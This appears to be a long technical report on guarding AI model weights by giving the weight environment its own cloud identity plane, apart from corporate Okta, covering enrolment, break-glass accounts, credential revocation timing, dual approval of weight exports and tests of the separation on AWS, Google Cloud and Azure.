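AWS's *Manage your identity source* confirms that an AWS organization can have only one Identity Center identity source. A company can set up additional Identity Center instances for single accounts, but AWS intends those for applications. Only the organization-wide instance gives people access to AWS accounts, and each management account can have only one, according to AWS's *Organization instances of IAM Identity Center*.

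The built-in directory is the default in a new organization, so the company only has to leave it in place. It should decide on the identity source before adding anyone. AWS's *Confirm your identity sources in IAM Identity Center* warns that changing the source later might remove every assignment, which would lock out all users, including Identity Center's own administrator.

There is a way around the one-source limit. Since June 30, 2026, AWS (2026) has let customers' own applications get AWS credentials for people who signed in through an outside provider. An administrator first registers that provider with Identity Center as a "trusted token issuer". If the provider were the corporate Okta org, the process would be:

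1. An engineer signs in to the application through Okta.
2. Okta gives the application a signed token that names her.
3. The application exchanges this token for an Identity Center token.
4. The application uses the new token to list her AWS accounts and roles and to collect temporary credentials for them.

She doesn't have to sign in to Identity Center, so her hardware key there gives no protection. An intruder who controlled Okta and could use the application might therefore reach the weights with her access. AWS doesn't let customers restrict such an application to particular accounts or roles. The feature is off until an administrator enables it for an application, and nobody should enable it in the weight organization.

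### 3. Enrol people in person

A new user's first sign-in can depend on email. According to AWS's *Username in sign-in CloudTrail events*, a user created with the `CreateUser` API call receives a one-time password at first sign-in, which CloudTrail logs as `EMAIL_OTP`. Anyone who can read that mailbox could enrol in the user's place. The administrator should instead create each user in the console, generate a one-time password there and hand it over in person.

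For each of the 11 people, the meeting goes like this:

1. The administrator checks the person's name against the approved list, and a colleague who knows them confirms who they are.
2. The person signs in on their new laptop with the one-time password and chooses their own.
3. They register two hardware keys, and the administrator writes down the serial numbers.
4. They sign out and sign in again with each key, to make sure both work.
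5. They keep one key and lock the other in a safe.

At 20 minutes each, this takes less than four hours and uses 22 keys. Afterwards the administrator sets Identity Center to require a key at every sign-in, turns off authenticator apps, blocks anyone who has no registered device, and stops users from adding devices themselves. A thief with an engineer's password then can't enrol another key.

### 4. Appoint separate administrators

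The three administrators should have no power over other people's accounts in the corporate provider. The company can check this by comparing their names with its lists of Okta super administrators, help-desk staff and administrators of the corporate AWS organization. The three administrators can keep ordinary corporate accounts for email and chat.

None of the three administrators should be able to change access to the weights alone. AWS can require several people to approve some actions, but not changes to users or roles. The company can instead keep its access settings as code and require a second administrator to approve each change before a program in the management account applies it. The administrators then need only read access for everyday work. Because the program can change access, the map of who can produce a login should include it and anyone who can edit it.

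### 5. Set up dedicated workstations

Each of the 11 laptops should run a browser with personal profiles blocked, the tools needed for AWS, and little else. The company should not join them to its corporate directory or device management system.

The company should also keep the corporate security team's monitoring software off these laptops. Products that watch laptops for malware often let an analyst run commands remotely, so someone who took over an analyst's account could use an engineer's open AWS session. The weight administrators can manage a separate installation of the same product for these laptops, and can also install updates by hand.

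### 6. Move recovery email and phone numbers

The company should put its root email addresses on the new domain, along with the addresses of its 11 Identity Center users. This means departing from AWS's advice. *SEC01-BP02 Secure account root user and properties* recommends a root address on the corporate domain, preferably a distribution list, so that it keeps working when people leave. But the same guidance treats DNS, email servers and telephone providers as part of the critical security perimeter, because account recovery relies on them. If corporate IT runs all of these, it can help someone recover a root login. A distribution list on the new domain will also keep working when people leave.

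The new domain's registrar and email host have their own recovery procedures. If the registrar sends password resets to a corporate mailbox, an intruder in the corporate systems could take over the domain and then receive email sent to the root user's address. Keeping printed recovery codes in a safe avoids this. AWS also warns against hosting the mailbox inside the account it is meant to recover.

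AWS recommends giving the root mailbox and the phone number to two different groups so that no single person controls both. Two of the three administrators can share the mailbox, and the third can share the phone with an approved engineer, which adds nobody to the list of 11.

A root user can have up to eight multifactor devices, but AWS's guidance conflicts on whether the company can recover access if it loses them all. SEC01-BP02 states that registering more than one device turns off recovery for a lost device, while the root user guide describes recovery by email and phone. The company should keep the root user's security keys in at least two places in case recovery fails. It should also guard the mailbox and phone, because an attacker might be able to use them to recover access.

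### 7. Give programs their own identities

A training job inside the weight accounts can use an AWS role attached to the machine it runs on, without an outside provider, so the weight accounts don't need to trust the corporate GitHub organization or any other corporate OIDC provider. Programs on machines outside AWS can use Roles Anywhere, but the certificates it relies on must not come from the corporate certificate authority.

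The weight environment still needs new code. Corporate build systems usually push code into a cloud account, which requires a role in that account. Instead, the build system can publish a signed release to storage that the weight environment can read. A program in the weight environment downloads the release, checks its signature, and installs it after two people in the weight plane approve. The build system then has no login to the weight accounts, although a reviewer could still miss malicious code in a release.

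### 8. Send logs out one way

The corporate security team needs to see what happens in the weight accounts without being able to change anything there. By default, AWS shows only recent events in the CloudTrail console, so the company has to create a trail, which delivers events continuously to storage. The company should keep one copy inside the weight organization, locked against deletion for a fixed period. A role on the weight side should write a second copy to a corporate storage bucket. That role should only be able to add files to the bucket, and the corporate account should get no role in the weight accounts.

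Security products can reopen this path. Many vendors ask for a role that can read a customer's settings, and some ask for one that can change them during an attack. Corporate analysts who see something suspicious should phone a weight administrator instead, which delays the response by a few minutes.

Anyone who reads the logs can also learn who the approved engineers are and when they work, which would help an attacker phish them by phone. The company can replace names with numbers in the corporate copy and keep the list matching numbers to names in the weight environment.

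This arrangement stays one-way only as long as the permissions don't change. On an isolated network, a company could use a data diode, a device that physically lets data pass in only one direction.

### Differences on Google Cloud and Azure

The sequence is the same on the other two clouds, and the laptops don't change. The other steps differ as follows:

| Step | Google Cloud | Azure |
| --- | --- | --- |
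| Separate organization | A second Cloud Identity account, with its own domain and organization | A second Entra tenant, with new subscriptions |
| Identity source | Users in Cloud Identity, with no workforce pool | Users created in the new tenant, with no guests |
| Keys | Required for everyone, including super administrators | A sign-in policy that accepts only phishing-resistant methods |
| Administrators | New super administrators | New Global Administrators |
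| Recovery | DNS for the new domain kept away from corporate IT | Recovery methods registered at the enrolment meeting |
| Programs | Service accounts attached to machines, without downloadable keys | Managed identities |
| Logs | An export from the organization to outside storage | An export from the tenant and each subscription |

On Google Cloud, a project's allow policy can include users from other organizations, so one mistaken entry could let in a corporate user. To prevent this, the company should set an organization policy that admits only identities from its new Cloud Identity account.

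New Entra tenants have a similar weakness. Microsoft's *Overview* explains that no users synchronize from other tenants by default, but people in the tenant can invite guests from any outside Entra organization. Guests sign in at their home tenant, so a guest from the corporate tenant would restore the dependence on that tenant. The administrators should turn off guest invitations on the first day.

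Recovery on Azure has become somewhat safer. Microsoft planned to limit self-service password resets to methods that users have registered themselves, starting September 7, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra pushes passkeys, tightens identity security*. An administrator who changes the phone number on an engineer's record should then be unable to use that number for a self-service reset.

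### Requiring both planes to approve an export

An export is any transfer of weights out of the weight environment, for example to a partner's cloud. In the build so far, an intruder who takes over the weight plane can approve an export without anyone else. If someone in each plane has to approve it, the intruder needs to control both planes.

AWS's ready-made feature covers only part of this. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists operations in just two services, AWS Backup and AWS Payment Cryptography, so the feature cannot stop anyone from reading weights in ordinary storage. It can protect backups in what AWS calls a logically air-gapped vault. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* recommends this setup:

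1. The company creates a second organization with its own Identity Center and appoints an approval team there.
2. The vault's owner links the vault to that team. From then on, removing the team requires the team's own approval.
3. A recovery account in the second organization requests access to the vault, and the team members receive an email.
4. AWS grants access if enough members approve before the request expires.

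AWS designed this setup for recovering from an attack on the main organization. The recovery account and the approval team are in the same organization, so if the company used the setup for exports, someone who controlled that organization's sign-in could both request an export and approve it. The company should instead put the requesting account in the weight organization and the approval team in the corporate one. AWS lets customers share approval teams with individual accounts in other organizations, so this should work, but the company would have to test it.

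Since May 2026, AWS has also required approvers to enter a six-digit code that it sends to their registered email address (AWS, 2026). This helps little against an intruder who controls the corporate plane, because they can probably read the approvers' email too.

For weights in ordinary storage, the company has to build its own gate, a program that controls the only permitted way to export them. An engineer submits the file's cryptographic hash, its destination and the reason for the export. One approver in each plane signs the request with a hardware key, and the gate releases the file only if both signatures are valid. The gate should check the signatures against its own stored list of keys instead of looking up the approvers in Okta or Identity Center. An intruder who took over Okta could then sign in as the corporate approver but could not produce the approver's signature.

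The weight administrators remain a problem, because they could change the gate's list of keys or open another network connection. Changes to either should also need approval from both planes, but someone with full control of the AWS organization could remove that requirement. If the company runs the data center, hardware limits on outgoing data would still apply to that person. Old versions of a model are easier to protect, because the company can encrypt them twice, with one key in each organization, so that neither plane can decrypt them alone. This doesn't work for a model in use.

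The main drawback is delay. Suppose the company exports weights every two weeks, the slower approver takes four hours, and the gate then waits 24 hours so that someone can object. Each export then waits 28 hours, which adds up to about 30 days over a year's 26 exports. The company can use much of this time for safety tests and other preparations. Unless the company pays approvers to be on call, a request made at 5 p.m. on a Friday would wait 64 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, before anyone looked at it.

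AWS suggests that multi-party approval may not suit operations that need immediate execution. Companies can avoid some urgent exports by leaving the previous version of the model at the destination, so staff can go back to it if the new one fails. Each plane also needs at least two approvers, or one person's absence could stop every export. AWS's feature also depends on its US East (N. Virginia) region, the only one where approval teams exist.

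### How the planes become linked again

People mostly undo the separation to save themselves work. Each of these changes leaves a trace:

| What someone does | Setting to check | Log entry to watch for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synchronizes corporate users into Identity Center | The identity source, which should be the built-in directory | `CreateUser` from `identitystore-scim.amazonaws.com` |
| Lets an application use corporate logins | "Enable AWS account access" on any application | `PutApplicationAccessScope` |
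| Lets a shared deployment pipeline into a weight account | Role trust policies that name an outside account or OIDC provider | A role session with the identity type `AWSAccount`, or `AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity` |
| Stores root passwords in the corporate vault | Who administers the vault, and how they sign in | Any root sign-in, and the vault's record of sharing |
| Gives the corporate help desk reset rights | Roles that can change users' passwords or multifactor devices | Such a change from `sso-directory.amazonaws.com` by anyone except the three administrators |
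| Synchronizes users or groups between Entra tenants | "Allow user synchronization into this tenant" and "Allow group synchronization into this tenant" | "Add a partner to cross-tenant access setting" or "Update a partner cross-tenant access setting" |

User synchronization is hard to switch on by accident in AWS because it requires changing the identity source, which may remove everyone's access. If an organization once used synchronization and still has an old SCIM token, the log may miss that token's activity. AWS notes that customers might have to replace tokens created before September 2024 to see it.

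The alert for the pipeline entry should compare the account number with a list of the organization's own accounts, because AWS records the type `AWSAccount` whenever another account assumes a role that the customer owns, even if that account is one of the company's other weight accounts. A pipeline that signs in through OIDC, as GitHub Actions does, produces the `AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity` event instead.

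Wharton Computing, the business school's IT department, keeps root passwords for its AWS accounts in a shared Dashlane folder that only its infrastructure team can open. But Dashlane's administrators can grant access to the folder, so a map of who can get the root passwords should include them. Wharton reduces the danger by blocking almost everything a root user can do. A company protecting model weights should keep the root password on paper in a safe, apart from the hardware keys.

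Help Net Security reports that Microsoft is testing an expansion of Azure's Security Operator role, which is intended for responding to attacks. The expanded role will let analysts force password resets and remove authentication methods for anyone who isn't an administrator, and that usually includes the approved engineers. If the company gave its corporate security team this role in the weight tenant, the team could do much of what the help desk could do before the separation. The tenant's audit log records new role assignments, and each one should raise an alert.

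### Group synchronization between Entra tenants

Group synchronization is a new way to link two Entra tenants. Microsoft (2025) announced it in December 2025 and planned general availability for the end of May 2026. Help Net Security's June roundup lists it among the finished features. It saves a company from maintaining the same group in several tenants, but separation requires that work.

According to Microsoft's *What is cross-tenant synchronization?*, an administrator of the receiving tenant must first allow synchronization. The sending tenant's administrators then choose which users and groups to send, and updates start every 40 minutes. Synchronized users still sign in at their home tenant. If a weight administrator gives a synchronized group a role on a weight subscription, the corporate tenant's administrators decide who can read the weights.

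This outcome takes two mistakes, because synchronization doesn't change groups that the weight tenant created itself. Synchronization also can't create the protected, role-assignable groups described earlier, so a weight tenant that gives Azure roles only to those groups or to named individuals is safe from this link.

If an administrator blocks a synchronized user in the weight tenant, the block lasts only until someone changes the user's record in the corporate tenant. The next synchronization then enables the user again. A new job title or office could be enough to trigger this.

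Intruders might also enable these settings themselves. Splunk's *O365 Cross-Tenant Access Change* reports that attackers have changed victims' cross-tenant policies to move between tenants or keep their access. KQL Search publishes a query that finds such changes in the Entra audit log, including changes to the default setting for all outside tenants. Microsoft records changes to the synchronization job in a separate part of the log, Account provisioning, so an alert should cover both kinds of change.

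### Joiners and leavers

An entry in the personnel system should not give anyone access to the weights. When an engineer joins the weights team, her manager asks for access in writing, and two weight administrators approve it. One of them then enrols her in person, with permissions that expire on a set date. The administrators should also check whether anyone else can be removed from the access list, since small groups tend to grow.

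Leavers are harder, because the company has given up the automatic synchronization that would disable their logins. Three measures can replace it.

Every day, the personnel system writes a list of leavers to storage that the weight environment can read. A program in the weight environment disables any user on that list. It can't add or re-enable anyone, so an intruder in the corporate systems who tampered with the list could lock engineers out but not let anyone in. To limit such lockouts, the program should need an administrator's approval to disable more than two people a day or to disable any administrator.

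The earlier recommendation was for **permissions to expire after a week**. On AWS, the company can give each of the eight engineers their own permission set, with an end date in its policy. Each week, an administrator extends the end date after the engineer's manager confirms that the engineer still needs access. Access also expires for people who change teams within the company, whom the removal notice would miss. Google Cloud supports end dates in allow policies, and Help Net Security reports that Microsoft is previewing time-limited Azure role assignments with requests and approvals.

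**Once a month, two people compare the directory with a signed paper list.** In the example, they should find 11 users, 22 hardware keys, no outside identity providers and no trusted token issuers. Entra can now show all the accounts in a connected application, including ones that no longer belong to anyone, but connecting the weight directory to the corporate tenant to use this feature would create another link between the planes.

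If all goes well, someone who leaves loses access within a day. If the notice fails, the time limit ends their access within a week, and the leftover user record shows up in the monthly count.

Administrators should end a leaver's sessions before deleting the user record. AWS's *Considerations for changing your identity source* warns that a disabled or deleted user with an open session can keep using the AWS access portal for up to two hours, and that administrators can't end those sessions from the Identity Center console after deleting the user. They should also collect the laptop and both keys. If the company is dismissing someone, it should tell an administrator before the meeting. When an administrator leaves, the others also have to replace the recovery codes and change who controls the root mailbox or phone.

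## Revoking access, surviving outages and testing the separation

When an engineer leaves or someone steals her login, an administrator usually starts by disabling her account at the identity provider. This stops new sign-ins but often leaves her open cloud sessions running.

### What keeps working after an administrator disables a login

Suppose an approved engineer assumes an AWS role at 09:55, an intruder copies the credentials, and an administrator disables the engineer's login at 10:00. The copied credentials still work until 21:55 if the role allows 12-hour sessions, or until 10:55 if it allows one-hour sessions.

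A one-hour session may still be too long. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a one-terabyte model takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes to copy. An intruder who starts at 10:00 would get all of it with the 12-hour credentials and about 40% with the one-hour credentials. At ten gigabits per second, the copy takes 13 minutes, so neither session limit would prevent it. Short sessions help, but a limit on how much data can leave is still needed.

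AWS's *Understanding authentication sessions in IAM Identity Center* explains that role sessions run independently so that a long job doesn't stop when a login ends. Removing someone from a group doesn't end their role sessions either. The same page describes a second session at the AWS access portal, where users pick an account and a role. An administrator can let that session last up to 90 days, and Identity Center doesn't support logout messages from an outside provider. If a company disables the engineer only in Okta, an intruder with her portal cookie may be able to keep collecting new role credentials. With an eight-hour portal session that began at 09:55, the last set of one-hour credentials would expire just before 18:55.

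AWS's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when an administrator disables the user in Identity Center itself. The page on sessions states that she loses access to the portal immediately, but *Revoke user access* warns that a disabled user with an open portal session can continue to take on new roles until somebody removes her assignments. The company should plan for the second case and test which is correct by timing how long a disabled user can still take on new roles.

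### Cutting off one person sooner

On AWS, the quickest way to revoke a user's access is a service control policy that denies her every action. AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* recommends attaching the policy to the accounts in advance with a placeholder user ID. In an emergency, an administrator replaces the placeholder with the user's Identity Center ID, which stays the same even if her username or email address changes. The policy then blocks her in all those accounts, even in sessions that are already open.

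AWS's full procedure for one user is:

1. Add her ID to the deny policy.
2. Remove all her assignments, both direct and through groups, in Identity Center and in account access manager.
3. Disable her at the outside identity provider, if there is one.
4. Delete her open portal session.
5. Disable her in Identity Center.
6. Leave the deny policy in place for at least 12 hours, until any role session she might have has expired.

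Steps 4 and 5 are easy to reverse by mistake. Once an administrator has disabled a user, he can no longer end her session from the console, so he has to re-enable her, end the session and disable her again.

In the example company, changes to access need two administrators, but one should be able to add a name to the deny policy without the other's approval. Removing a name should still require both. An intruder who misused the power to add names could lock people out but not let anyone in.

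The deny policy has two gaps. Service control policies don't restrict the management account, so an administrator who works there needs separate treatment. The policy also names a person, so it won't block an access key that an intruder created under another name.

Roles that don't come from Identity Center permission sets have their own "Revoke active sessions" button. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, clicking it blocks everyone who assumed the role before the click or within about 30 seconds after it. Colleagues who share the role have to sign in again, and the intruder can too if their way in is still open.

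In **Google Cloud**, suspending a user's account in Google's own directory usually stops an access token within a few seconds, according to *All access tokens aren't created equal* (2023). For people who sign in through an outside provider, the customer sets the session length on the workforce pool, from 15 minutes to 12 hours, with a default of one hour (Google Cloud's *Manage workforce identity pool providers* gives the command). An administrator can use a deny policy to block a token that is still valid.

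Programs are harder to cut off on Google Cloud. Nobody can revoke a service account's access token, which lasts up to an hour by default and up to 12 if the company has extended the limit. Deleting the service account key used to obtain the token doesn't help, because tokens already issued from that key remain valid, according to Google Cloud's *Package google.iam.admin.v1*. The administrator has to disable the service account or apply a deny policy to it, and keep that block in place until the token expires. Google Cloud warns that disabling the account immediately cuts off every program that uses it.

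Older Google Cloud customers should also check how often their staff have to sign in again. According to Google Cloud, new customers get a 16-hour session limit, but organizations created before 2023 may never require staff to sign in again. In that case, a copied refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens, could work indefinitely.

To cut off a user's access in **Azure**, Microsoft tells administrators to disable her account, revoke her refresh tokens and disable her devices. The access tokens she already holds can still work after these steps, because they last about an hour. Microsoft offers continuous access evaluation to end them sooner. With this feature, Entra ID notifies a service when someone disables a user or resets her password. Microsoft aims for a near-immediate response but allows for delays of up to 15 minutes.

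Most Azure services don't appear to support this feature. The security company ERNW requested tokens for hundreds of Microsoft services and looked for the field that marks support. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) reports that 33 of the 740 services the company could check had the field. There was no sign of it for Azure Resource Manager, Key Vault and Storage, which matter most for weights. An intruder with a copied token could therefore keep reading weights for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the engineer's account.

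Even where a service supports the feature, it applies only if the program requesting the token asks for it, so someone with a stolen refresh token can request an ordinary access token instead. Tokens that use the feature can last up to 28 hours, though ERNW saw this at only seven of the 33 services.

To cut off access faster on Azure, the company can remove the engineer's role on the weight subscription or block all network access to the storage. Removing the role should work within minutes because Azure keeps role assignments separately from the token, but the company should time this too.

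| Credential | How long it can last after someone disables the login | Faster way to stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AWS role session | Up to 12 hours | Deny policy naming the user |
| Google federated token | Up to 12 hours, one by default | Deny policy, or disabling the whole pool |
| Google service account token | Not affected by a person's login | Disabling the service account |
| Azure access token for storage | Up to about 90 minutes | Removing the role or closing the network |

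### The order of response when the provider is suspect

Disabling users one at a time is no use if the intruder controls the provider, because they can create another user or enable the old one. The company has to act from the cloud side, in this order:

1. Cut the trust. On an AWS account with direct federation, an administrator removes the provider from every role's trust policy. With Identity Center, a prepared service control policy can deny everything to the roles that Identity Center created. On Google Cloud, the administrator should disable the workforce pool and not just the provider inside it. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* states that disabling the pool stops existing tokens, whereas after disabling only the provider, Google Cloud continues to accept them.
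2. Sign in with a break-glass account. If no trusted administrator has a cloud session open, this has to come before step 1.
3. End the remaining role sessions. An intruder may have used one role to take on another that the first step didn't cover. AWS lets a policy deny all temporary credentials issued before a given time, and putting this condition in a service control policy should cover every weight account at once. It will also interrupt training jobs until they fetch new credentials.
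4. Look for whatever the intruder added: users, access keys, applications, identity providers, and roles that trust an outside account. Google also lists new service account keys and project-level SSH keys, which give access to individual machines.
5. Rotate every credential that the intruder could have read, including the ones nobody thinks are in use, which is how Cloudflare came to suffer its second intrusion.
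6. Restore the trust with a new signing certificate and new synchronization tokens, starting with a few people.

Investigators must remove the trust in the identity provider before revoking sessions, because AWS's time-based denial doesn't affect anyone who signs in afterwards. Before rotating credentials, they should search for any access key or identity provider that the intruder added, because it will keep working after everyone else's credentials are replaced. The time-based denial doesn't affect long-lived keys, so investigators should disable any suspect key as soon as they find it.

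Staff should do all this from laptops the intruder can't have touched. Google warns that an attacker who still controls a workstation may copy the new tokens as soon as the user signs in again.

Re-enabling a Google workforce pool makes its unexpired tokens work again, so the company should first wait out the longest session the pool allows. The same applies to removing AWS's deny policies. Before restoring trust, administrators should also make a new list of who can produce a login and compare it with the last one.

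The first step isn't possible in Azure, because every subscription depends on its Entra tenant. If the company suspects that the tenant is compromised, it can disable the decryption keys it keeps outside Azure, as suggested earlier, and shut down the machines that have already decrypted the weights.

With a separate identity plane, most of this work falls outside the accounts that hold the weights. If somebody takes over the corporate Okta org, the administrators of those accounts have no trust relationship with it to revoke. They only need to check that nobody has created one.

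People may hesitate to cut the trust, because doing so locks out every legitimate user and the evidence at that point may be only one strange login. But for the three weight accounts, eight engineers would lose perhaps a day's work in a false alarm, while a stolen model can't be recovered. So the company should name the people who can order the cut and let each of them do it without asking a manager. Google warns that the response may be slower if one team runs the cloud console and another runs the user directory, since each has only some of the necessary powers.

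### Identity outages

An identity provider can also fail without being attacked. AWS's public summary of its October 2025 disruption describes a fault in DynamoDB, a database service, in the N. Virginia region. Customers whose Identity Center was in that region couldn't sign in through it from 11:51 p.m. Pacific time on October 19 until 1:25 a.m. the next day. Root users and some federated users also got errors when opening the console in other regions.

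Four months earlier, on June 12, Cloudflare had an outage of 2 hours and 28 minutes. Cloudflare Access, which checks people's identity before they can open a company's applications, refused every login that depended on identity during the outage. Cloudflare traced the failure to one of its storage services, which relied partly on another company's cloud. Access refuses logins it can't check, which is the safe choice, but it meant that a failure at a supplier customers may not have known about locked them out.

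Long sessions let engineers keep working during a sign-in outage. If sign-in failed at 10:00 for as long as it did at AWS, it would return at 11:34. An engineer with 12-hour credentials issued at 09:55 wouldn't notice, while one with one-hour credentials would lose 39 minutes. That seems a small loss for cutting the life of stolen credentials by 11 hours. Programs that use roles attached to their machines don't go through staff sign-in, so a training job may well keep running during the outage.

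The more serious problem is that administrators can't sign in during an outage to stop an intruder who already has a session. A second identity plane doesn't necessarily fix this. If the corporate and weight organizations both host their Identity Center in N. Virginia, the same fault will disable both, so the weight organization should use a different region.

### Break-glass accounts

A break-glass account is meant for these situations, but it's also an unusually good way in for an attacker because its powerful permissions never expire and hardly anyone looks at it. The map of who can produce a login should include everyone who could use such an account.

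One emergency account is too few, because a lost key or a mistake in its settings would leave the company with no way in during an emergency. Microsoft advises customers to have at least two. More than two or three would be hard to guard, so the example company should create two users in the weight organization's management account. Each should be able to take on an emergency role in the weight accounts but have no access keys for programs.

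The role should have only the permissions that likely emergencies require. Most emergencies call for blocking people, ending sessions and reading logs, none of which requires decrypting the weights. The policy that cuts off Identity Center's roles must exempt this one, or the company will lock itself out during an emergency.

Each account has two hardware keys, which the company should keep in safes in different buildings. The passwords should be on paper in other safes, and nobody should be able to open both a password safe and a key safe. Two of the three administrators then have to cooperate to sign in, and the list of people who can sign in doesn't grow unless a security guard or office manager knows the combinations. The company shouldn't keep any of these details only in the corporate password manager or wiki, which staff may not be able to open during an outage.

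Any use of the emergency accounts, or any change to them, should trigger a phone call to at least two people through a service that doesn't depend on either identity plane. Changes matter because an intruder with administrative access could register another key on an emergency account and use it months later. The accounts are normally unused, so someone should respond to every alert immediately.

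Staff should rehearse with each account every three months, and whenever an administrator leaves. They take a clean laptop, open the safes, sign in, add a test user's ID to the deny policy, confirm that the user is blocked, and undo the change. They then replace the password and reseal the envelopes. The people who receive the alerts shouldn't know the date in advance, so that the rehearsal also tests whether they respond.

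An intruder might cause a lockout to make staff use the emergency login, then capture the session on an infected laptop. The company should therefore store a laptop with the emergency keys and use it only for emergency logins. It should also decide beforehand which outages justify opening the safe. Waiting out a fault like AWS's would usually be safer, unless there are signs of an intruder.

### Three acceptance tests

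A company can follow every step in this report and still have a forgotten connection between the two planes. These tests look for one:

| Test | Pass | Fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch off the corporate provider for the weight staff for a full working day | All 11 people sign in from scratch and do their normal work | Anyone can't sign in or finish an essential task |
| Give a test team corporate super-administrator rights for two weeks | The team gets into ordinary corporate accounts but never obtains a weight role | The team obtains credentials for any role in a weight account, even briefly |
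| Remove a leaver who has sessions open | Every request fails after the agreed time limit | Any request succeeds after the limit |

The company can simulate an outage of the corporate provider without stopping everyone's work. To do this, it suspends the 11 people's corporate accounts and blocks their weight laptops from reaching the corporate Okta org. The 11 people have to sign out first, because old sessions could otherwise hide a dependence for up to 12 hours. They then sign back in, start a job that decrypts a model, open the recovery mailbox and answer a test alert. An export that needs a corporate approver should fail, as intended. If anything else fails, the weight environment still relies on the corporate provider somewhere.

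To attack from the corporate side, the test team gets super-administrator rights in the corporate Okta org and administrative rights in the corporate AWS organization. It may reset passwords, add identity providers, change build jobs, read corporate email and phone the weight administrators under a false name. To prove success, the team only has to use a weight role to look up in AWS which identity the credentials belong to, so nobody needs to touch the real weights.

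The team should start by trying to break into an ordinary corporate account, such as the one for the website. If it can't, its failure to reach the weights is weak evidence that the separation works. Two weeks without success isn't proof either, since a state group might spend a year trying, so the team should also report any partial route, such as a signed release that it altered and one of the two reviewers approved.

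This test is dangerous because it gives a few more people, for two weeks, the powers the company most fears losing. Their rights should expire automatically, and someone outside the team should watch the logs and record every change. When the test ends, the company has to remove any user, key or provider the team added, which is good practice for step 4 of the response.

This test measures how long a leaver keeps access after being removed. Just before it starts, a volunteer with an engineer's normal permissions opens the portal, the console and a command-line session, so that the credentials are as fresh as possible. The command-line credentials are also copied to a second machine. Scripts then make a harmless request with each session every ten seconds, the interval ERNW used in its timing tests, and an administrator removes the volunteer as they would a leaver.

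The company needs a time limit for revoking access in each kind of departure. For an emergency, five minutes from the order to the last successful request is a reasonable target on AWS, because the deny policy already exists. A routine departure could allow one hour after the removal, which matches the one-hour sessions. Timing should start when the manager gives the order rather than when the administrator opens the console, since finding the right person may take longer than changing the policy.

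Insinuator reports that Microsoft Graph took from a few seconds to several minutes to reject a token for the same event. The company should therefore repeat the test at least three times, including once at night, and use the slowest result.
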